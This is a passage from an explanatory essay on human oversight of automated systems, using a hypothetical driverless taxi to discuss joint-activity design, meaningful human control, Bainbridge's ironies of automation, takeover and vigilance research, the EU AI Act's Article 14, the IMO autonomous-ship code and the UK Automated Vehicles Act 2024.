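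Johnson and colleagues demonstrate the method on a robot from Fong's 2001 thesis, which had almost the same problem as the taxi. When the robot could not determine whether it could drive through an obstacle, it sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a person's handheld computer. If no answer came in time, it decided on its own. The robot rates yellow for interpreting obstacles, and the person can make it more reliable. For this to work, the person must be able to see the obstacle, the robot must predictably ask before it proceeds, and the answer must change what the robot does.

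An engineer might fill in the table for the taxi as follows, with the software as performer and the remote assistant as supporter.

| What the task needs | Software | Assistant | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the gap | Green | Red: she has no measurements of her own | None | None | None |
| Working out what the cones close | Yellow | Yellow | She sees the whole street, including other traffic | She knows when the taxi will ask and how long it will wait | She can correct the software's reading or answer "I can't tell" |
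| Deciding whether to go | Yellow | Yellow | She sees the path the taxi intends to take | She knows what a "yes" will set off | Her "no" keeps the taxi where it is |
| Steering through the gap | Green | Red: she has no steering controls | None | None | None |
| Stopping for a worker who steps out | Yellow | Red: her reply would come too late | None | None | None |

The engineer should concentrate on the last row, because the software is not fully reliable at stopping and the assistant cannot help. IHMC's team had the same problem with its robot's footsteps. With a network delay of at least half a second, the operator could do little to keep the robot balanced, so the team put much of its effort into the walking software.

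The third row returns to the question that function allocation left open, whether the assistant's "yes" was permission or just information. The colours don't settle this, because they rate only what each party is able to do, not what it is allowed to do. Johnson and colleagues count permissions and prohibitions among the relationships between parties, but the colour code has no way to show them. The engineer has to write down under "Direct" whether a "no" always holds the taxi back and whether a "yes" always sends it forward. The method makes this gap in the specification hard to miss but gives no guidance on how to fill it.

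A full analysis would also reverse the roles. If the assistant does the interpreting, she is also rated yellow, because a camera may miss part of the street. The software could support her with a second view or any record of planned roadworks. The engineer could also add a column for the repair crew. A worker standing beside the cones knows best what the cones close off, but may be unable to tell the taxi unless its software can read hand signals.

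### What the contest tested

The method's main practical test was the DARPA contest, in which 26 teams from eight countries competed. DARPA limited how much data the teams could exchange with the robot, to encourage them to let it work alone. IHMC's team accepted a penalty for using more data so that its operator could stay involved. It won with 52 points out of 60, while the runner-up scored 39 and the third team 34. Its robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's, and the team credits its score to its ability to recover from such mishaps.

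The score is evidence that a team using the method could build a very good system, but it doesn't isolate what the method contributed. The winners may also have had better walking software or a more skilful operator, and no team built the same system both with and without the method. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented their displays without the method. They also cite their 2012 experiment, in which design choices affected performance. That finding supports the advice to re-examine the whole system after each change, but the experiment did not compare their method with others.

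In the contest's hose task, the operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen, and the rest by controlling the robot's joints individually. By the team's account, three of the five attempts would have failed without the joint controls, though a designer who looked only at average use would probably have removed them. This is a good reason to keep more than one way of sharing a task between operator and robot, at least where people have time to switch between them.

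The contest also shows that joint design can include ordinary function allocation. The team had the operator recognise the hose because people do this easily and the team thought software would never do it as reliably. A follower of Fitts would have made the same choice for the same reason.

Broader experimental evidence supports the claim that automation changes how people work. Merat and Louw's simulator study and the experiments that Onnasch and colleagues pooled, both described in the previous section, fit Dekker and Woods's account of changed practice. They do not support the stronger claim that dividing tasks is useless, since Onnasch and colleagues ranked designs by how much the machine did to get their result.

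Hollnagel and Woods's boundary rule is a convention for analysts, so an experiment could test whether it is useful but not whether it is true. But people on both sides of the dispute about levels of automation accept the argument for studying teams. David Kaber defends the levels, while Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that they predict performance. Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber wants to broaden the models to include teamwork and trust, and they heartily agree.

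### Who answers for a shared decision

Critics object that if everything in a system is shared, nobody is answerable for it and no regulator can certify it. Grote (2023), in *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence*, helps to explain the concern about answerability. Grote argues that accountability should always match control, because otherwise people have to answer for actions they had no influence over. On Grote's definition, accountable people must explain and justify their conduct to a body that can question it, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences.

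If the taxi injures a road worker, the assistant can explain why she said yes and an engineer may be able to explain what the software did with her answer, but neither can explain the other's part. Neither controlled the whole decision, so by Grote's principle neither should have to answer for all of it. Grote wants specialists to help match control and accountability for everyone involved in building and using AI systems, rather than leave nobody accountable. Grote thinks accountability too often falls on individual users, such as the occupant of a self-driving car, who may understand the system least.

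The second half of the objection is that a joint system is hard to certify. An inspector can put a vehicle on a test track, but a joint system also includes whichever assistant is on duty, and different people draw its boundary differently. It is also hard to give final approval to a table that engineers keep revising.

Supporters of the joint view can reply that people and machines can share work without sharing every aspect of it. Palanque describes a framework called RCRAFT in *A Groupware and Automation Design Perspective on HumanS-AutomationS Teaming*. Designers using it separately allocate tasks, resources, authority, transfers of control and responsibility. The party that starts a transfer of control need not have the authority to decide who receives it. In the taxi's case, the software could do all the driving and decide when to ask for help, while only the assistant would have the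 authority to decide whether the taxi passed the cones.

RCRAFT is less helpful on responsibility. Palanque counts any party as at least partly accountable for a result if its activity influences that result. By this definition, the assistant and the software are both accountable for the injury, as is anyone else whose work influenced it. This is close to what Hart called causal responsibility, and it is too broad for a court to use in deciding who should pay. Palanque also describes seven types of collaboration between people and machines. In the middle type, people and machines share authority and responsibility equally, which is the arrangement that worries the critics. His paper is a position paper and does not test either scheme.

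The reply on certification is stronger, because engineers can list the points where people and machines interact and examine each one. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a way to do this early in design. The analyst diagrams what each party does and marks every point where one passes something to the other. She checks each point against a list of possible failures, such as an output that changes too easily or a user who relies on it for the wrong purpose, then traces each failure to its causes and effects.

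Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary air traffic control system in which software recommends an order for aircraft to land. One possible failure is a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. The controller might then follow it blindly or, after several bad experiences, start ignoring all of the software's recommendations. They list possible causes of this failure, including unusual data and a recommended order that keeps changing in response to small changes in the input. They offer no fixed procedure for the tracing step, which they say depends on the system.

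A regulator could use such an analysis without deciding where the assistant's part ends and the software's begins. An inspector could check that the assistant always receives a view of the whole street, and that the taxi stays still whenever she answers "no". These checks would not guarantee that she answers correctly at the end of a long shift, but the company could test that by showing assistants recorded road closures and counting their mistakes.

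Holders of the joint view offer less guidance on who should be held responsible, although they can sometimes rule someone out. Frizell and Weir argue that if a system relies on a person to step in at short notice and the person fails, the operator is not at fault. A court or an injured road worker still needs to know who is at fault, and analysing how the parties depend on one another will not by itself identify the responsible party.

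## The view that a person must stay in charge, and whether a person can

A third view starts from the injured road worker's question of whom to hold responsible. Its supporters want a person to stay in charge of any automated system that can do serious harm. This view has shaped European Union law on AI and the first international code for autonomous ships. The view assumes that the person in charge can do the job, and psychologists have collected evidence against that assumption since the 1940s.

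### Two conditions for control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments agreed that people should keep such control, but policy-makers had no detailed theory of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a theory intended for cars as well as weapons.

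They start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. It holds that people are responsible for an action if the process behind their decision can respond to strong reasons for doing otherwise and is their own. An agoraphobic who cannot go outside to help a stranger recognises the reason to go but cannot act on it. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. By contrast, a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they chose to rely on chance.

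Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process through which people act. This gives them two conditions, both of them necessary:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, the system would behave differently.
- Tracing: at least one person among those who design or use the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person also understands that others may legitimately hold them to account for it.

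Good results are not enough for tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It sorted new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The hypothetical taxi at the road closure could meet either condition and fail the other. Suppose its software has learned to stop for the flashing lamps that crews usually hang on barriers, but ignores the barriers themselves. The taxi stops at closures until a crew forgets the lamps, so the system fails the tracking condition. It still meets the tracing condition, because an engineer at the company knows how the software works and accepts that people will blame her if it goes wrong.

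Suppose the company fixes this fault. Its engineers know that the taxi still misreads a few closures, but they assume the remote assistants will answer for those. The assistants accept the responsibility but overestimate the software, because nobody has shown them its mistakes. The taxi may now track human reasons well enough, but nobody both understands its limits and expects to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between a weapon's programmers and the commanders who use it, and think it leaves a responsibility gap.

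Neither condition requires a person at the controls. Some critics of autonomous weapons want an operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happens, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a designer, a legislator or a commander can also exercise control, from far away and long beforehand. If a car cannot deal safely with cyclists, a city could still keep it under meaningful control by giving it a separate lane. Having a person present is also not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has no meaningful control over what follows.

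This flexibility makes the account hard to use as a test, because somebody has to decide whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them, and the answers vary with the setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept the uncomfortable consequence that a weapon that helps a commander carry out an unlawful attack can be under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants and the commander can answer for it. But they also say that if a design relies on a driver to supervise the car, someone has to find out whether drivers are able and motivated to do it, and researchers can check this directly.

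### What European law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, turns the demand for human control into a duty on companies. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseers to:

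- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

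The European Union postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

Neither date brings driverless taxis directly under Article 14. Cars belong to Section B of Annex I, as do the civil aviation security products and the two- and three-wheel vehicles listed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025). The institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the amended Act's provisions apply to these products, and Article 14 is not one of them. The high-risk requirements can still influence the detailed rules for such products.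 Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII* reproduces a clause that refers to those requirements in connection with future rules for farm vehicles.

The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where it will limit requirements such as Article 14 for the products in Section A of the same annex. It may limit them only where other EU law on the product protects people at least as well.

The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias has drawn particular criticism. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also argues that a duty to make people aware of something is difficult to enforce. A provider can show that it warned the overseers, but that is little evidence that a tired overseer will still question the system's output after forty cases.

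### The master of a ship without a crew

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships. The U.S. Coast Guard (2026) describes it as a non-mandatory framework for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, in force since 1 July 2026. Member states can therefore try it before work begins on making it binding, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). A mandatory version is expected to enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*.

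Under the code, a ship with nobody on board still has a master. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* states that the master retains overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from elsewhere. gCaptain explains that the master may work from a remote operations centre on shore. If crew or other people are on board, the master should be on board too. Infomarine reports that IMO's safety committee reaffirmed this provision while finalising the code.

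This makes it clear who is responsible for the ship's safety, which is role responsibility in Hart's sense, but it does not guarantee that the master has control. If the radio link failed, as in Porter and colleagues' imaginary collision, a master on shore would keep overall responsibility but could not act on it. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, much would depend on what the master knew before the voyage. A master who understood how heavy rain and salt on the cameras affected the software, and sent the ship out anyway, could fairly be asked to explain that decision.

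### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983 a psychologist at University College London explained why supervising automation can be harder than doing the work by hand. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had in mind industrial process plants and aircraft, where automation handled normal operation and a person took over when something went wrong. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the leftover tasks, as Jordan had warned, and designers may do little to support them.
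2. The job now consists of monitoring the automation and taking over if it fails.
3. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. A practised operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, in few actions. One who has spent a long time monitoring may overcorrect, and then cannot tell whether the odd readings come from the fault or from her own handling.
4. It also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves. People build up such knowledge by acting and seeing the results, and they recall it more easily if they use it often.
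5. It requires an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator facing a sudden fault has no time for that.
6. The call to take over usually comes when the process is misbehaving, so the operator needs more skill than average and a lighter workload, and has neither.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge claimed that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators log readings does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Companies also often install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task; at best, the operator can judge whether the decisions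 look acceptable.

She also expected some of the damage to come later, because the first people to supervise an automated plant had run it by hand and could draw on that experience, but later generations would not have it. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may therefore require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge supported her argument with other people's studies and some observation, but ran no experiment of her own to test it. Researchers have since tested several steps of the argument, mostly with drivers.

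### How long a takeover takes

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies of drivers who had to resume control from an automated car. Mean take-over times averaged about 2.7 seconds across experimental conditions and ranged from 0.7 to almost 20. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and about 600 metres in 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They were quicker in urgent situations and when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone.

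Ordinary drivers probably take longer than the experimental average of 2.7 seconds. People in an experiment know that something is likely to happen, and those who had already done one takeover in the session were faster at the next. A driver on the motorway might go months between requests. Zhang and colleagues also found that conditions with longer average times had a wider spread, and designers have to allow for the slowest drivers as well as the typical one.

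Drivers also take much longer to resume control when nothing forces them to hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to take over at their own pace. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and those busy with another task were slower and varied more in their times. This suggests that many of the short times in other experiments reflect how fast people can react under pressure rather than how long they need to understand the traffic.

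A takeover continues after the driver has touched the wheel. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer stably after resuming control. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues compared warnings of five and seven seconds. Drivers given the shorter warning decided faster but generally responded less well. Both findings fit Bainbridge's point that a person who takes over lacks a picture of the process. A rule that requires drivers to respond within a few seconds may get quick responses from drivers who don't yet understand the situation.

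### Feeling in control

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) at Delft tried to measure meaningful human control in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. They put 24 people in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset. The car kept a steady 50 kilometres an hour, and the participants could only steer. They had to overtake slower traffic on a two-way road with help from automation. Once in every automated drive, the automation silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and the car would hit the motorcycle unless the driver intervened.

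Each person did four automated drives in each of two modes. In shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel continuously. In traded control, the automation stopped steering completely once the driver pushed hard enough, then resumed about a second after the driver stopped. In shared control, drivers reacted faster to the failures, needed less force, and had more time left at their closest approach to a collision.

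After each drive, the participants rated how much they felt in control and responsible, among other things. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between these ratings and how people drove, and the data confirmed only one. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Contrary to prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly tended to report more control.

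That last result is a reason to doubt that overseers can reliably report how well they are overseeing. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control. They call their evidence preliminary, since the participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from one university community. The participants also knew that failures would come and met eight of them in about a quarter of an hour, whereas Bainbridge described a long wait for a rare fault. The faster reactions in shared control are encouraging evidence for keeping drivers active, but they do not show how drivers would behave after a month without a failure.

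The experiment also covers only part of the theory it draws on. It measured how the driver felt, but an engineer or a regulator who never sits in the car can meet the tracing condition. And the automation followed a fixed path that took no account of the driver, so her feeling that the car "understood" her cannot show that it was tracking her reasons.

### Watching for a long time

Bainbridge's half-hour limit came from the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who wanted to know why wartime radar operators missed signals. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes how he asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps and to report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. Over two hours, they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

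These results are less extreme than Bainbridge's wording suggests. Mackworth's observers still caught most of the signals at the end of the second hour, so monitoring was possible but unreliable. The difference may not matter much to a designer, because missing one in four signals is far too many when a supervisor is the only protection against a fault that could kill someone.

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) found a similar decline in a more realistic setting. Twenty-two people watched the road for hazards from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. In the last ten minutes, their detection rate was 30% lower than in the first ten, and they responded more slowly to the hazards they did notice. The task contained far more hazards than an ordinary drive. It is hard to say whether this made the decline larger or smaller than it would be on the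 road, because frequent events give people something to do but also make the job more tiring.

### Whether skills fade

The best-known recent evidence on skill loss comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to point out suspicious growths. They compared examinations that doctors did without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

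The doctors were experienced, so inexperience does not explain the fall. But this was an observational study, and the mix of patients, the doctors' workload or something else may have changed between the two periods. In the 734 examinations done with the software after its introduction, the detection rate was 25.3%, still below the earlier rate without it. Either the software failed to make up for the skill the doctors had lost, or another change lowered detection in both groups. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill.

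In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Bainbridge thought both manual and mental skills would suffer, and on this evidence she was closer to right about the mental skills. A company therefore can't assume that a supervisor who still handles the controls well is ready.

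Her worry about later generations concerns people who never acquire the skill at all. Trifonov and Levit (2026), in *The generative paradox*, point out that detecting the loss of an ability requires a different comparison from detecting a failure to develop one. They cite a field experiment on school-type mathematics in which unrestricted access to generative AI improved people's results while they had it but lowered their short-term results without it. A version with safeguards that teachers had helped to design largely avoided the loss. Trifonov and Levit want designers who divide work between people and AI to aim for the skill people retain as well as the quality of the immediate result. They write about education, but a hospital that trains young doctors alongside detection software faces the same choice.

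### Green's objection

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that a rule requiring human supervision may do harm if people supervise badly. He surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee software used in government decisions and concluded, from research on how people use such software, that they cannot do what the policies expect. The policies then make flawed or controversial software look acceptable. An agency can adopt a doubtful tool for deciding, say, who gets a benefit, and reassure critics that an official reviews every case. If the tool causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the official.

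Green would require an agency to justify using the software at all, and to produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need approval before going ahead. This moves much of the control from the person at the screen to an institution that decides beforehand whether to allow the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept that as a form of meaningful human control, since they never required the person at the screen to hold that control.

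Green's objection applies to Article 14, though the article's wording offers a partial answer. Most of its list describes things that overseers should be able to do, so a company could supply a manual and a stop button without checking whether anyone uses them in time. However, the article also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". A regulator could rely on that word to ask for trials that measure how many realistic faults overseers catch.

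People who want to keep a supervisor have three main replies to the evidence, and each of them has been tried.

The first is to monitor the driver. A camera can detect that she is looking at her phone and sound a warning, which addresses the kind of inattention seen before the fatal 2018 collision with an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise very reliable automation on a test track for about half an hour, after which the car failed to avoid a stationary vehicle or a bag in its path. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 still crashed while looking at the object, including some who had been told the system's limits. These drivers apparently expected the car to deal with it, and a camera that tracks where drivers look cannot detect whether they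 have realised that they need to act.

Designers can also have the system ask for help less often and give people more time to answer. Research on takeovers supports early warnings that drivers can hear or feel. However, asking less often gives people less practice. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get a lot of practice; a driver who hears one request a year gets almost none. A remote assistant who answers questions from many vehicles gets more practice, but she has to divide her attention among them.

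Companies can also make supervisors practise. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator sessions where that is impractical. She warned that no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should cover general strategies as well as specific responses. The colonoscopy study suggests that even frequent practice may not be enough. Doctors still did almost half of their examinations without the software after its introduction, but their detection rate fell anyway, possibly because they had lost skill.

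### Jobs a supervisor can do

Bainbridge sorted her remedies by how much time a fault leaves, which is a good guide to what a person can contribute. If a process can safely keep running for several minutes while operators work out what is wrong, they can shut it down by hand. If it fails within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and engineers should not build the process if they cannot make that response reliable and a failure would be unacceptable. Between these cases, operators can gain time with well-rehearsed actions that need little thought, provided they keep practicing them on a realistic simulator.

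By this standard, the evidence is against relying on a person to watch a system that rarely fails, notice a silent fault and correct it within a few seconds. Driver monitoring makes this arrangement safer but not dependable. Human supervision may still be worth having as an extra protection, since a supervisor who catches three faults in four prevents some accidents, but nobody should approve a system on the assumption that she will catch them all.

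A person has a better chance when the system stops first and sends a specific question. The taxi at the cones is stationary when the assistant gets its question, so she does not have to keep watch or take over a moving car. She can still be wrong, as the agent in the Austin school-bus case was. There is also some support for keeping a driver's hands and mind on the task, as in the shared steering that George and colleagues tried, but only from a small experiment with frequent failures.

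Decisions made before the system runs avoid most of the problems with attention and speed. An official can refuse to approve software for benefits claims, and a manager can keep taxis off streets where their cameras perform badly. These people have time to look at evidence and consult others, and Green's proposal depends on their doing so. Automation bias and commercial pressure can still affect their decisions.

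A master on shore is well suited to deciding whether a ship is fit to sail. Judging by the evidence from drivers, the master is poorly suited to taking over near another vessel after hours of quiet monitoring, unless the ship gives a long warning. Ships move more slowly than cars and usually have more room, which may give the master the minutes that Bainbridge thought an operator needed. IMO's member states could test this while the code is still voluntary by interrupting masters on shore at unexpected moments and timing how long they take to understand what is around the ship.

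## The view that the company behind the system should answer for it

The company that builds or operates a system makes most of the decisions that people can make calmly before it runs. A fourth view holds that the company should therefore answer for what the system does. Supporters accept that drivers and remote assistants make mistakes, but want the law to consider the company first and individuals afterwards.

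The company behind the hypothetical taxi, unlike its remote assistant, chose the design, including the cameras, the wording of the question and the number of taxis each assistant handles. It also holds the recordings that show what the software detected, and it can fix the fault across the whole fleet with one software update. It can afford to compensate a road worker for a lifelong injury, which an assistant on an hourly wage could hardly do.

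Of these reasons, only the company's choice of design has much to do with blame, and it fits Grote's principle that accountability should match control. The company's data, money and ability to fix the fault would be reasons to turn to it even if its engineers had done everything reasonable. Britain and the European Union have both passed laws that follow this reasoning. The British law deals mainly with who must keep a vehicle safe, and the EU law with who compensates people for harm.

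### Britain's self-driving test

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the government to authorise a vehicle only if its maker designed or adapted it with a feature that lets it travel autonomously, and it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls its motion and no one is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately.

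A Level 2 car fails this test however well it steers, because its driver has to watch the road. The hypothetical taxi could pass, since its assistant only answers questions. Taxis would probably fail if a company's remote staff watched every one of them continuously, ready to brake, because the Act does not require the person monitoring to be inside the vehicle.

"Safely" means to an acceptable standard of safety, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. The transport secretary assesses both for particular places and circumstances, so a taxi might pass for dry city streets but not for snow. A statement of safety principles guides the assessment and must aim to make vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government consulted on ten draft principles until 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety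 Principles For Automated Vehicles*. Parliament still has to approve the final version, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. Until it does, the transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle.

### The authorised self-driving entity

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. According to an overview of the Act on Mondaq, this will probably be the carmaker or the software developer in most cases. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. A public register gives its name, so an injured road worker would not have to work out which company is responsible for the vehicle.

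The transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the entity's agreement if the vehicle no longer passes the test or has committed even one traffic infraction. The Act also provides for compliance notices and financial penalties. It does not treat the company as a driver who can be convicted of careless driving.

Some of the Act's heavier criminal penalties concern information. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds information it must provide. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. The government can require the company to nominate an individual responsible for its information. If the company commits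 the basic offence, that individual is also guilty unless they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. A senior manager who consented to the offence is guilty too. These penalties make sense if the company's main advantage over a regulator is that it knows more about the vehicle.

### The user-in-charge and the limits of immunity

Some authorised vehicles will still need a person who can take over, much as a Level 3 car does. The Act calls this person the "user-in-charge", meaning someone who is in the vehicle and in position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an authorised feature is engaged. If the car swerves into a motorcyclist while the user-in-charge is reading, she has not committed an offence arising from the way it was driven.

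UK Parliament limited this immunity in several ways. The user-in-charge can still be guilty of an offence that:

- concerns her own condition or qualifications, such as being drunk or having no licence
- arises from where the car has stopped, if she chose to leave it there
- arises from not paying a road toll or charge
- happens while the feature is running outside its authorised places and circumstances because she tampered with the car, or knew that someone else had
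- happens after the time for a takeover has run out

A separate offence covers using an automated vehicle whose condition a careful user would recognise as obviously dangerous when she engages the feature.

The takeover rule matters most for safety. When the user must take over, the car issues a "transition demand", which starts a transition period. The government must set requirements designed to ensure, as far as practicable, that she can perceive the demand and has enough time to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely and legally during the period, alert her again when it ends, and deal safely with the situation if she does not respond. Her immunity stops at the end of the period, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with her not responding.

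Experiments on takeovers suggest that this period will be hard to choose. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, drivers who could take their time needed up to about 26 seconds to take over. If the government chose a period that suited the average driver, slower drivers would lose their immunity before they understood the traffic. The Act's wording favours slower drivers, because the period must be long enough to prepare as well as to take hold of the wheel.

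A driver's immunity can also cover the moments after she takes over from the car. If a collision results from something the car did earlier, she is not guilty unless her own driving also fell below the standard reasonably expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. A court would have to decide whether those circumstances include the fact that she was absorbed in a book ten seconds earlier.

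In a criminal trial, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. The best evidence will usually be the car's records, which the company is likely to hold. Mondaq's *The UK's automated vehicles (AV) regime is moving into its next phase* (2026) identifies access to this data as one of the main unsettled issues for insurers, who need to know whether the person or the system was driving. A driver facing prosecution needs the data at least as much as insurers do.

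### Journeys with no user in charge

The hypothetical taxi has a passenger but nobody in a position to drive. For such journeys, the Act allows the government to license operators, who would have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor a licensed operator overseeing it would be an offence, and causing a death by doing so could lead to life imprisonment.

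The operator and the self-driving entity could be one company or two. The table shows how the Act divides responsibility between them and a user-in-charge.

| Party | Who it might be | What it answers for | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Carmaker or software developer | Keeping the vehicle able to pass the self-driving test | Loss of the authorisation, financial penalties, prosecution over safety information |
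| Licensed operator | Taxi company | Detecting and responding to problems during journeys with no user in charge | Loss of its licence, prosecution over safety information |
| User-in-charge | Person in the driving seat | Her fitness to drive, and the driving once the transition period ends | Prosecution as a driver |

The remote assistant does not appear in the table. If her wrong "yes" sends the taxi past the cones, the operator has to explain how it responded to the problem, and the entity has to explain why the software acted on her answer. A regulator would know which organisations to ask without first settling whether she or the software made the decision, even if both organisations had contributed.

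### What is in force

Most of this scheme does not yet apply. According to the official notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, only Part 7, on general matters, took effect on the day the Act was passed, and ministers choose the dates for the rest. The official text as of 12 June 2026 still marked the provisions on the self-driving test, the self-driving entity, operator licensing and the user-in-charge's immunity as "prospective". The government aims to have the full framework in place in the second half of 2027.

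Since 1 January 2026, the existing offences of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts have covered software. Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for a permit to carry passengers in self-driving vehicles, or in trials of them, without a taxi or private hire licence. The local licensing authority must consent, though six weeks of silence counts as consent. The Department for Transport promises independent assessment, monitoring and enforcement in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026). The Act's civil penalties for breaking permit conditions were not yet in force in June, so the main sanction was suspending or withdrawing the permit.

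London's first commercial service began on 3 September 2026, when Uber and the British company Wayve started carrying paying passengers under private hire vehicle licences rather than the new permits, as Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. No operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. In the Uber and Wayve cars, a licensed driver must sit in the driver's seat, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible throughout, even while software drives. Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses* reports that Freenow by Lyft, a taxi-booking company, hopes to introduce fully driverless cars in 2027.

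For now, a law that predates the software makes the person in the driver's seat responsible for the software's driving. That person's job is to monitor the software, and people do this kind of monitoring unreliably.

### Who may say "self-driving"

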